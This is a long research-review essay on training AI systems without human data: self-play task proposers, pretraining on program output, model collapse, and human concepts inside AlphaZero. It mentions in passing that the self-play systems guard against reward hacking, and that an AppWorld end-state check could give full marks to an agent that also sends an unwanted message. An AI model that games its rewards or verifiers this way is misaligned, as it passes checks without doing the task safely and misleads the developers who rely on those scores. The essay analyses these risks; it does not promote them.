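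Nothing in the loop checks whether the hinted answer is better, and a misleading hint would also change the probabilities. The larger the share of pairs in which the hinted answer is worse, the weaker the paper's mathematical guarantee. The system also needs protections against reward hacking, so it penalises long hints and repeated questions, and discards the half of the pairs with the largest δ, where the hint is more likely to have given the answer away. After two rounds, the average over the seven measures rose from 33.95% to 35.43% for Qwen3 and from 42.77% to 43.90% for Llama. The gains are small, but most training questions asked for things like advice and writing, which no program can mark.

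### Using an end state as the answer

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) uses a more reliable check for agents that act in simulated settings. The proposer must carry out a task before setting it. In a simulated kitchen, for example, it might look around, wash an apple, put it in the fridge and then describe this as an instruction. The system saves the final state of the kitchen. The solver starts from the original state, sees only the instruction, and succeeds if it leaves the kitchen in the saved state. The task must be possible because the proposer has already done it, and no vote is needed because the system can check the result against the saved state.

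The proposer earns the most for difficulty when the solver succeeds half the time. Its difficulty reward is 1 − |2p̂ − 1|, where p̂ is the solver's measured success rate. A task the solver completes once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.25, compared with 0.875 in Absolute Zero. The proposer can also save intermediate states, such as the apple washed but not yet put away. A solver that doesn't finish the task gets partial credit for the saved states it reached.

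Liu and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks in text; ScienceWorld, which simulates simple science tasks in text; and AppWorld, which simulates phone and web applications. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed by a model with four billion weights in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and by one with 30 billion in AppWorld.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
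|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 17.14 | 7.03 | 25.15 |
| R-Zero, adapted to these settings | 24.28 | 24.76 | 47.32 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.07 | 42.92 | 59.67 |
| RL on human-written tasks | 95.71 | 49.63 | 62.65 |
| Explorer-Zero, then RL on human-written tasks | 98.57 | 63.26 | 69.20 |

Human-written tasks gave better results than self-set ones, though only by about three points in AppWorld. The adapted R-Zero used a vote, treating the most common final state among the solver's attempts as correct, and it helped in all three settings. But in a separate comparison, a proposer that wrote tasks without exploring, combined with the same kind of vote, left the ScienceWorld model at 4.80%, below where it started. Some of those tasks may have been impossible, so the vote may not be the only cause of the drop.

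Checking the end state works only as well as the comparison that developers program. In AppWorld, the comparison covers only applications that the task mentions and that changed when the proposer completed the task. A solver could complete the task, send an unwanted message from another application and still get full marks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the check measures whether the agent finished the task, not whether its actions were safe or appropriate. The settings also took a lot of human work. People spent five months generating the data for AppWorld alone.

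### When the tasks stop getting harder

Even with a perfect verifier, the loop can stall if the proposer finds a type of task that earns high reward and keeps writing variations on it. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) is named after this failure. R-Zero and G-Zero both penalise questions whose wording is too similar, but that wouldn't catch the same puzzle written in different words.

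Absolute Zero gives some evidence that the problem is manageable. The programs its model proposed became more complex and varied over training, although the reward didn't directly depend on either. On benchmarks that resemble the training puzzles, a model with three billion weights seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while larger models kept improving.

One way to stop the tasks from drifting is to bring back some human data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds a small pool of human-written tasks to R-Zero's loop. The proposer sees some of them as examples, and the solver practises on the medium-difficulty ones along with the synthetic tasks. An AI researcher with the same problem might also keep a little human data.

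Code can supply checkable tasks in some unexpected areas, including visual reasoning. In *MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), a model writes programs that draw pictures and then learns to answer questions about them, so it can practise without any photographs. But pictures made this way can't teach the model facts that someone has to record, such as what a particular street in Lagos looks like.

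### Whether the loop teaches anything new

Researchers disagree about whether RL mostly makes a language model more reliable at things it had already learned from human text or builds abilities it lacked. AlphaZero shows that RL can build new abilities, because its network started with random weights and so had no chess knowledge. But these language models start with a great deal of knowledge, and they have no search that produces better answers for them to copy. In most of these loops, they learn instead from whichever of their own attempts score well.

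The usual test is to give the starting model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 1% success rate on a problem will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. As described earlier, tests that allow many attempts led to opposite conclusions in Yue and colleagues' work and the ProRL experiments about whether training adds new abilities or makes old ones reliable. The main self-play results don't settle the question, because Zhao and colleagues graded one attempt per problem and Liu and colleagues averaged over four.

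Other details in these papers suggest that much of the gain came from abilities the models already had. Absolute Zero raised the general version of Qwen2.5-7B to an average of 46.8, about the same as the 46.7 scored by the version Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Llama-3.1-8B, which started much weaker, gained only 3.2 points. In G-Zero, the first hundred training pairs produced over 40% of the improvement in mathematics. Only about a tenth of the whole pool concerned mathematics, so probably only ten or so of those hundred pairs did. Ten examples can't teach much mathematics, but they could teach a model to work more carefully with what it knows. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model quickly reached the limit of its capacity.

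RL with pass-or-fail scores also has trouble going beyond what a model can already do. Many of these systems compare a group of G attempts at the same task and learn from the differences between their scores. If all the attempts pass or all fail, there is nothing to compare, and this happens with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With eight attempts and a 1% success rate, the model learns nothing from about 92% of groups because every attempt fails, and this share approaches 100% as the success rate approaches zero. Explorer-Zero's partial credit is one way around this, because two failed attempts can still get different scores if one got further than the other. The solver can learn the early steps first and build up to tasks it had never completed. In AppWorld, partial credit helped most on the tasks with the most complex solutions, as one would expect if the solver were learning this way.

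Explorer-Zero also provides the best evidence here that self-play can add to what a model can already do. Putting a few human demonstrations in the prompt, without any training, raised the ALFWorld score from 17% to as much as 34%, so some of the ability was already there. Self-play raised it to 85%. In ScienceWorld, a model trained with self-play before RL on human tasks scored almost 14 points higher than one trained only on the human tasks, though its 200 extra training steps may explain part of the difference. Byrnes's doubt about ProRL applies here too, since the model may already have managed each step of a task some of the time, and whether completing a long sequence of familiar steps reliably is a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

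The largest model in these experiments had 30 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about what much more RL would do to a frontier model. For models of this size, the evidence suggests that self-play mostly draws on what pretraining supplied, but that models do learn some new skills when a task has many steps and the verifier can give partial credit. A superhuman AI researcher that used only these methods would have to keep pretraining on human text, or find another way to give its successors the same start. If more RL does build new abilities, a successor could still begin with human text and end up with skills that depend little on it.

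## Pretraining a model on program output alone

The language models that learned from problems they set themselves had all been pretrained on human text. RL on language tasks needs a pretrained model to start from, but next-token prediction can train a randomly initialized network on any sequence with some pattern in it, even if no person wrote it.

Computer programs can produce such sequences without limit. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) only on the output of programs. A second transformer, which also started from random weights, wrote the programs. This is the most complete form of decoupled training that anyone has publicly tried on a model meant to predict text, images and sound.

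### What a program's output can teach

The idea goes back to a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. To predict how a sequence continues, his method weights every program that could have produced the sequence so far by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A ten-bit program counts eight times as much as a thirteen-bit one, so short programs dominate the prediction until the data rules them out. No computer can carry out the method in full, because there are infinitely many programs and some never stop.

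In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks to approximate Solomonoff's method. They ran random programs on a small universal computer, one that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, and trained the networks to predict the output. A network that did this perfectly would weigh programs much as Solomonoff's method does. Transformers trained this way also became slightly better at tasks they hadn't practised, such as reversing strings. But Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that human text is closely matched to the tasks people want done, whereas random programs need not be. A random program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but sampling one that does is extremely unlikely.

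*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) tested a similar approach on real data. Bloem passed random characters through randomly initialised networks, passed some of the results through further random networks, and trained transformers on the output. With no training on natural data, the transformers predicted Wikipedia, a German book and program code better than a Markov model, which predicts the next character by counting what followed the last few characters earlier in the passage. Larger transformers did better. But the transformers failed at some very simple artificial sequences, such as six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse.

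A model can learn this way even though classical information theory implies that processing data can't add information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the classical measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer would learn nothing from AlphaZero's games, because it could work out perfect play from the rules. A real network doesn't have that much computing power, so it has to store what it discovers in its weights.

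Finzi and colleagues use the term "epiplexity" for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough way to measure it is to train a model on the data and add up how far the loss (the prediction error) is above its final value during training. If the loss at five equally spaced points is 8, 6, 5, 4 and 4 bits, the total is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. Random bytes score zero because the loss never falls, and a file of zeros scores very little because the loss falls almost at once. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity doesn't show whether the structure is useful for any particular task.

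### A generator that adapts to the learner

Most random programs produce output with little to learn from, so Cowsik and colleagues also train the generator that writes the programs. In each round, the generator writes new programs, a universal computer runs them, and a learner trains to predict the output one byte at a time. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and any computer file is a series of bytes, so researchers can later test the same learner on text, pictures or sound.

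The programming language has eight instructions for moving along a row of memory cells, adding or subtracting one, looping, and reading or printing a byte. The program +[.++] sets a cell to 1, then repeatedly prints the cell and adds 2, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Every string of instructions runs, and a step limit stops programs that would otherwise run forever. The learner also trains on some programs from earlier rounds and on slightly altered versions of programs that earned a reward.

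RL trains the generator. If the reward were simply how hard the learner finds the output to predict, the generator could earn a high reward forever by writing programs that read random bytes and print them. The learner can't learn anything from these bytes, so its loss stays at about 8 bits per byte however long it trains. Absolute Zero avoided this problem by giving its proposer no reward for tasks that the solver never solved.

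Cowsik and colleagues instead reward programs related to what the learner has recently managed to learn. For a program with output y, the reward is

r = |⟨∇L(y; θ_now), P ⊙ (θ_past − θ_now)⟩|.

θ_now is the learner's current weights, and θ_past is its weights from halfway through the training so far. The gradient ∇L shows how the loss on y would change if each weight rose slightly. P adjusts for the different step sizes that training uses for different weights. The brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.

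In an invented example that ignores P, a learner has two weights. Since the halfway point, the first weight has risen by 2 and the second hasn't changed, so θ_past − θ_now is (−2, 0).

- A program with gradient (−0.5, 0.1) earns 1.0, because raising the first weight further would improve the learner's predictions.
- A program with gradient (0, −0.9) earns nothing, although the learner predicts it badly, because it would require changing a weight that recent learning hasn't moved.
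- A program that the learner has mastered has a gradient close to zero, so it earns almost nothing.

Random bytes should also get little reward, because the changes they cause in the model differ from one sample to the next and don't add up in any lasting direction. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so the generator is also rewarded for programs that recent learning has made harder to predict. Cowsik and colleagues chose this formula after trying several on small models. Without the bars, predictions improved on text but got worse on most other data.

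### Tests on text, images, audio and DNA

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on natural data without adjusting its weights. They measured its loss in bits per byte. A model that considers all 256 bytes equally likely scores 8. Each result in the table comes from averaging the predictions of four models with one million weights each. For the middle row, the researchers randomly shuffled the rewards among the programs in each round.

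| Source of programs | Text | Images | Audio | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random programs | 7.75 | 7.83 | 3.93 | 3.02 |
| Generator with shuffled rewards | 5.96 | 7.14 | 2.91 | 2.50 |
| Generator with the real rewards | 5.34 | 5.96 | 2.27 | 2.29 |

The real rewards gave the best result in every column. But when the rewards were shuffled, about three-quarters of the improvement over random programs remained on text, and a little over a third on images. Evidently something besides the choice of which programs to reward was helping. Perhaps it was the reuse of old programs, but the experiment doesn't settle this. The reward does favor more useful programs, since reversing its sign raised the loss on text to 10.62, which is worse than guessing.

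These losses are still far above the roughly one bit per byte that large language models trained on text reach, so a model at 5.34 has learned very little about English. It can detect within a passage that some letters are common and that certain strings recur, which requires no prior knowledge of the language.

The DNA result is also less impressive than it looks. The file uses only eight symbols, the four DNA bases in upper and lower case, so a model that has learned this can score 3 bits per symbol by guessing uniformly among them. Lower case typically marks repetitive stretches, and if the case of the next letter were fully predictable, a model could score 2 bits by guessing only the base. The model scored 2.29 bits, so it may have learned the format of the file and almost nothing about genetics.

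With larger models and more training, the loss fell steadily on every type of data. Cowsik and colleagues fitted each curve with

L(C) = E + A·C^(−b),

where C is compute, E is the level that the loss approaches and b sets how fast it gets there. For text, b was 0.123, so ten times the compute removes about 25% of the loss above E. Published values for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. The similar exponents don't mean that the models predict text equally well, because b describes only the rate of approach, and E can be much higher for a model that has never seen any text.

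Training on random programs alone improved predictions much more slowly, even though the random programs came from the same language. One reason may be that the generator had already written programs for Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences by round 512. The researchers found none of these in 164 million random programs, which implies that random sampling would take more than 53,000 rounds on average to find each one. They also trained new learners on programs collected from the generator up to different points in its training. Collections that included later programs had higher epiplexity and led to better predictions on text, audio and images.

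Another comparison used random grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings. If X can become either 4 or 7 X 9, for example, the grammar can produce 4, 7 4 9 and 7 7 4 9 9. People chose this kind of data because its nested structure resembles that of language. It gave better results than self-play on text and code, but self-play did much better on images, music and speech. An AI researcher that only needed a model of text might therefore do better with a designed source of synthetic data than with an open search through programs.

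### Learning a rule from examples

The learner could also infer some rules from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. On the addition task, it might see 3, 5, 8, then 10, 7, 17, and have to continue 20, 4. With enough examples, it reached almost 100% accuracy at reversing strings, looking up paired values, and tracking a stack (a list in which the last item added is the first removed). It also improved at addition and at finding the largest or smallest number. Models trained on random programs showed little of this ability, and those trained on grammars did well mainly at looking up pairs.

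On addition, the learner first guessed common bytes, then copied numbers from the examples, and then became much less certain. After about four examples it added the lower half of each number's binary digits correctly, and after eight it could add the upper half too. This is better evidence of general pattern-finding than a small fall in the loss on text, because copying familiar strings wouldn't produce the right sums. The tasks are still much simpler than anything people use a language model for.

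### Universal structure and contingent information

Cowsik and colleagues explain these results by separating two things that data can teach. Universal structure consists of regularities shared by many sources of data, such as copying, recursion and nesting. Contingent information is specific to a particular world or source. A model given Portuguese recipes could use universal structure to notice that each begins with a list in the same format, but it would need information from Portuguese speakers to know that *bacalhau* is cod.

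They build this distinction into a standard formula for a model's loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ.

N is the number of weights, D_c is the amount of contingent information and D_u is the amount of universal structure. E is the part of the data that no model can predict, and the other letters are constants. Nobody can count D_c and D_u directly, the way they can count tokens, because a single sentence may supply both.

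If D_c is zero, the third term is infinite, which can't be right, because even a model that guesses evenly among all bytes has a loss of only 8 bits per byte. Cowsik and colleagues therefore treat that term as a fixed amount when a model trains without natural data. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this amount is 2.0 bits, E is 0.8, the limit on model size adds 0.2, C is 3 and γ is 0.25. The last column shows a model that has learned enough facts to reduce the contingent term to 0.3.

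| D_u | Universal term | Loss with no contingent information | Loss with contingent information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 4.30 |
| 16 | 1.50 | 4.50 | 2.80 |
| 256 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 2.05 |
| 65,536 | 0.19 | 3.19 | 1.49 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.00 | 1.30 |

The first model's loss stays above 3.0 bits however much universal structure it learns. A larger network could lower that floor to 2.8 bits at best. Missing facts account for 2.0 bits of the loss. A model could get these facts from a long enough input, such as one that includes a dictionary, but the dictionary would then be supplying the contingent information.

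The formula fits the observed steady improvement towards a floor if self-play produces universal structure at a suitable rate. This is weak support, because the experiments never measure D_c and D_u separately and other explanations could produce the same curves. Cowsik and colleagues cautiously suggest that universal structure may account for an important part of what models gain from more natural data. They cite the similarity between the exponents from self-play and those from ordinary pretraining, but for DNA the self-play exponent was 0.435, while the published values are 0.01 to 0.06.

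The basic distinction doesn't depend on the formula, because no amount of computation can show which of two equally possible worlds is real. Measurements can supply some of the missing facts, but facts about people, including what they value, have to come from people or from observing them.

### Using program output alongside natural data

Cowsik and colleagues don't see this kind of pretraining as a replacement for natural data. They also tested it as a first stage before ordinary pretraining, using a model with 24.4 million weights. Starting from the self-play weights, the model finished training after 421 million tokens of image data instead of 588 million, and after 320 million tokens of audio instead of 496 million. It also learned faster from text. The gap in loss between the two starting points had narrowed considerably by the end, so the main benefit was faster training.

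Bloem found a similar result when he trained his models further on Wikipedia and on the Linux source code. After pretraining on roughly 20 million synthetic examples, the models got close to their final performance about a million examples sooner. Neither comparison counts the compute used for the synthetic stage, and that stage is worthwhile only if developers reuse the resulting model many times or run short of natural data. An AI researcher with plenty of compute and little new human text might accept using more compute to need less text.

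Cowsik and colleagues trained models with at most 25 million weights, and each could read only 4,096 bytes at once, or roughly 700 English words. The method might stop working at larger scales, and they suggest that larger models may need a more expressive programming language. Natural data also influenced the training indirectly. They used the loss on text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so those two tests weren't fully independent. They also added ten shortcuts to the programming language, based on patterns common in programs that people write.

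Theory also gives a reason for caution, because a predictor that is nearly ideal on average over a mixture of programs can still do badly on one of them. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers a predictor whose loss on a fixed mixture is higher than the ideal predictor's by a small amount η. Its extra error on data from a particular program of length K bits can be as large as about η·2^K. Ignoring constants, an average extra loss of 0.01 allows an extra error of about 10 on a ten-bit program and about 10,000 on a twenty-bit one.

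This result is a worst case and doesn't directly cover a generator that keeps changing the mixture. But a program that reproduced human society in detail would presumably be very long, so good average results on short programs guarantee little about predicting people. Li and Teng conclude that developers should deliberately add data for important cases that are rare in the mixture. Their theory also somewhat supports mixing program output with real data.

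The risk can be greater for an agent that uses such a predictor to choose its actions. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that when both the world and the agent's actions were rare in training, their effects on the error multiply in the worst case. A planner also tends to pick actions for which the predictor wrongly predicts good results. In some proposals for safe agents, a mentor takes over when the agent's predictions cross a threshold, so errors in those predictions could change when the mentor takes over.

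Cowsik and colleagues report no experiment on whether people could understand the learner's internal concepts. They leave analysis of its circuits (groups of connected parts that carry out particular computations) to future work, and their account of how it learns to add is based only on its outputs. They identified the generator's mathematical sequences by searching for five families that mathematicians had already named, so the search would have missed any useful structure without a name.

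## What goes wrong when models learn from model output

The main technical objection to training without human data is model collapse. When each generation of models learns from the output of the one before, rare cases disappear and errors build up, until later models may produce nonsense. A superhuman AI researcher that trained its successors without human data would have to avoid this.

### Collapse in the simplest case

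Collapse can happen without a neural network. For example, we could measure the heights of n people and fit a normal distribution (a bell curve) to them. We then draw n imaginary heights from that curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat without measuring anyone else.

The standard method of fitting, maximum likelihood, picks the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. This variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because that mean fits the sample better than the true mean does, the estimate comes out slightly too low on average:

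E[σ²_{t+1}] = ((n − 1)/n) · E[σ²_t].

With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, so about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 rounds. The mean would also drift by roughly 5 or 6 cm over those rounds if heights started with a standard deviation of 7 cm.

Multiplying each estimate by n/(n − 1) keeps the expected variance constant, but it doesn't prevent collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024), the *Nature* paper that made the problem widely known, proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. This happens because changes multiply from round to round, so a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99% of the variance. Most runs shrink, while a few grow wide enough to keep the average constant. With n = 100, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds with the correction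 and about 13% without it.

Rare cases disappear first. If a case makes up a share q of a model's output, a sample of M examples misses it with probability (1 − q)^M. For a one-in-a-thousand case and a thousand examples, that is 37%. If the next model is trained on a sample that missed the case and only reproduces the frequencies in its data, it can never produce the case. Neural networks generalise, so they can write sentences they haven't seen, but they also add errors. Shumailov and colleagues list two sources of error besides sampling: the network may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best fit.

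The way developers generate text can also cause collapse. They often lower a model's "temperature", which makes likely words even likelier. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two options. If a model prefers one phrase to another by 60 to 40, and each generation learns perfectly from the last one's low-temperature output, the favoured phrase rises to 69%, 84%, 96% and then 99.8%. This would happen even with unlimited samples. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves a general version of this result, in which a single output eventually dominates the dataset.

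### The original language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million weights. They first fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block of the articles, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and so on for nine generations.

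They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity then rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations trained on no real articles, but only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the real articles. Given a passage about medieval church towers, one ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

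Because the outputs were so repetitive, the researchers also tried penalising repetition, but this roughly doubled the perplexity. The models had become more likely to produce text to which the original model would have assigned a high probability, but they also produced some text that it would almost never have written.

The experiment shows that collapse can happen in a language model, but it is weak evidence of how fast a frontier developer would run into it. The model was small, and the researchers fine-tuned it rather than pretraining each generation from scratch. They also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so rare wording was discarded before the next model was trained. Nobody checked the output for quality. According to Skai's *Τα μοντέλα AI θα αρχίσουν να «κανιβαλίζουν» τον εαυτό τους*, a Greek news report, nobody has yet observed full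 collapse in a deployed system.

### Adding new data to the old

The bell-curve example and the harsher version of the *Nature* experiment both discard the old data in every round. Developers don't have to do this. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared discarding the old data with keeping it. They pretrained language models of 9 to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and a fresh model then trained on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far.

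The loss on the original kind of story rose from round to round when new synthetic stories replaced the earlier training data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it, for every model size and temperature tested. The larger training set doesn't fully explain the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the set grew at the same rate but contained only synthetic stories.

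The mathematical analysis uses linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first round's error.

| Rounds | New data replaces old | Growing set, all from the latest model | New data joins old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| No limit | grows without limit | grows without limit | 1.64 |

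When each round's data is added to the old data, round i's data is only 1/i of the total. Its noise therefore shifts the fit by 1/i as much as the first round's noise did, and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so all the rounds together add at most about 1.64 times the squared error that the first round added.

Accumulation works less well in some other models. In a network that generates pictures of faces, the loss still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also warns that accumulating so much synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. The later models in the accumulating runs on TinyStories also trained for more steps, so their falling losses don't contradict this.

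Generating enough new data each round can in theory replace keeping the old data, but the amount needed becomes very large. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives an example in which each fit has a small bias, and the estimates stay close to the truth if the sample size grows somewhat faster than t², where t is the round number. By round 100, that means more than 10,000 times as much data as in the first round, so keeping the original data takes far fewer resources.

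GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories used as "real" data in the TinyStories experiment, so any human knowledge in them was second-hand. The later models still stayed stable because their training kept drawing on fixed data from outside their own loop, and that data didn't have to come directly from people.

### One outside data point in each round

An even smaller amount of outside data can prevent total collapse in some models. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) studies exponential families, a class of simple probability models that includes the bell curve and the coin toss. *Physical Review Letters* published a version in May 2026.

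A model of a coin is a number p, the probability of heads. In each round the model generates M tosses, and the fraction of heads becomes the new p. Eventually a round comes out all heads or all tails, after which p stays at 1 or 0 forever. If each round also includes one toss of a real coin, a model stuck on tails will eventually get a real head and can then generate heads again. One real toss per round is enough to keep the model from getting stuck permanently, however large M is.

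Avoiding collapse in this sense doesn't make the model accurate. For a fair coin, one real toss per round and a very large M, Jangjoo and colleagues' formula implies that p will wander and in the long run is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With a hundred real tosses per round, p would be within about seven percentage points of 50% roughly 95% of the time. So the amount of outside data still matters a great deal for accuracy, even though a single point prevents collapse.

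They also found that a prior, a built-in preference for some settings of the model over others, can prevent collapse without any outside data. But the model's long-run behaviour then depends only on the prior. The model loses whatever it learned from the original data, so its output stays varied but doesn't reflect the world accurately.

King's College London's announcement, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), overstates the result. It says that even one outside data point could prevent collapse "in all cases", but the preprint says that the effect depends on the model, the prior and the source of the outside data. Jangjoo and colleagues also acknowledge that large neural networks work in a very different regime, with far more adjustable numbers than classical statistics assumes. The announcement mentions similar evidence from Restricted Boltzmann Machines,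 a simple type of neural network, and says that tests on larger networks are still to come. The results so far don't show that one human-written sentence would protect a language model.

### Checking the output before training on it

A verifier can bring in outside information without adding any human text. Suppose it passes a correct answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. Keeping only the answers that pass changes the odds of a correct answer to

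odds after = odds before × a/b.

If 60% of a model's answers are correct, a verifier that passes 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones raises the correct share to 93%. If it passes correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the share stays at 60%. If wrong answers pass more often than correct ones, as can happen when a model votes on its own answers, filtering makes the data worse.

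AlphaZero and Absolute Zero both improved by training on their own output. The rules of the game provided an outside check for AlphaZero, and running the program did so for Absolute Zero. Both systems show that a model can learn from its own output without getting worse when something outside the model corrects it. They don't directly test whether language models collapse over generations, because neither involved pretraining a series of new models on their predecessors' text.

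A verifier keeps answers correct but not varied. Suppose a model proves a certain theorem by induction 98% of the time and by contradiction 2% of the time, and both proofs are valid. A sample of 100 proofs has a 13% chance of including none by contradiction. The proof checker would pass every proof in that sample, and the next model trained on it may never learn the rarer method. To prevent this, an AI researcher would need to reward variety separately or keep an archive of earlier solutions.

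Another remedy is to change the training loss. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reports on a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* of "truncated cross-entropy", a loss that gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts with great confidence, so that less predictable tokens have more influence on training. Models trained with it tolerated more than 2.3 times as high a proportion of synthetic data before they showed signs of collapse.

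The preprint *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes the same method and tests it on language models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, which are closer to current systems than the coin model is. The method delays collapse but doesn't prevent it. It can help a model retain rare material that is still in the data, but it can't recover what earlier generations have lost.

### What could replace human text as an anchor

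These results rule out training each model only on unchecked samples of the previous model's output, but not training on checked self-play or on a growing archive that keeps the original data. A competent AI researcher would know about collapse and could run fixed tests on each successor before using it to generate more data.

An AI researcher that generates its own training data would also have an advantage over developers who scrape the web, because it can record where every example came from. Shumailov and colleagues worry that nobody can reliably tell which web pages a model wrote. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows why those records would be useful, using a mathematical analysis of several models that learn from one another's output. In this analysis, a model can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing if everything it learns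 from can be traced back to stable sources, but it collapses if an unstable source influences it, even through several other models.

An outside anchor could be a proof checker, a compiler or a stream of laboratory measurements. Each protects only what it tests. A compiler will reject code that doesn't compile in every generation, but it won't detect whether the comments gradually lose the vocabulary people use to explain a program, or whether the generated data passes hidden traits from one model to the next.

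Knowledge about people still has to come from people, and mixing some archived human text into each generation's training data would protect many of the rare cases. But if the AI researcher's only goal were better theorem provers or faster code, the threat of model collapse would give it no reason to include that text. Its successors could keep getting better at that work while losing some of the less common knowledge about people that earlier models had.

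## Which concepts a model forms without human examples

A model trained without human data could avoid collapse and become very capable, but still represent the world using concepts that people don't have. The best evidence on whether this would happen comes from board games. AlphaZero learned chess using only the rules and games against itself. People have written about chess for centuries, so researchers have a long list of human concepts to look for inside AlphaZero.

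### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for these concepts with linear probes. A probe is a simple formula that tries to read a concept off a network's internal activity. Let z be the 16,384 numbers that one of AlphaZero's twenty layers produces for a position, and let c be the value of a concept in that position, such as how safe the king is. The probe's guess is

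ĉ = w·z + b.

The researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b on about 100,000 positions and tested the guess on others. They scored probes for concepts measured on a scale by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. A penalty kept most of the weights at zero, which made it harder for the probe to work out the concept by itself. The researchers also fitted probes to the raw board, to see what the network's own computation had added.

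Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose code includes human ideas such as mobility and king safety. McGrath and colleagues added 116 more, including forks and pins.

Many concepts started to become readable around step 32,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps. By step 64,000, a probe on the middle layers could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of the winner from the number of pieces on each side. By step 128,000, the resulting piece values were close to those beginners learn from books. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, compared games from different stages of training before he saw these results. He noticed that AlphaZero learned the value of pieces first and got better at judging king safety later, which fits the measurements.

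AlphaZero narrowed its choice of first move as it trained, though, while human players widened theirs over time. It began by treating all twenty possible first moves as equally good, which is 4.32 bits of uncertainty, and this fell to about 3 bits. Nearly all recorded human games from before 1800 open with the same move (0.33 bits), but by the end of the twentieth century the uncertainty in top players' first moves had risen to 1.87 bits.

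These results are good evidence that a system can arrive at human ideas without human examples, but McGrath and colleagues warn that probes measure only correlation. They didn't suppress the pattern for king safety to see whether AlphaZero then played differently, so the pattern might have little effect on its moves. The positions also came from human games, so a probe could fit well on those and fail on positions that people never reach.

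Much of what the network computes remained unexplained. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard or impossible to read from any layer, perhaps because of the penalty on weights. For threats and the balance of material, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. Later layers had either discarded the information or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. McGrath and colleagues also split each layer's activity into 36 recurring patterns without specifying any concepts in advance. A few were easy to understand, such as a count of the opposing pieces that could move to each square. But they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers, which are closest to the choice of move.

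*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) found a similar decline in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Probes detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. The paper calls the deeper layers "alien", but the result doesn't support so strong a word. A low score shows that a simple probe failed to find six particular concepts, which could still be there in a more complicated form.

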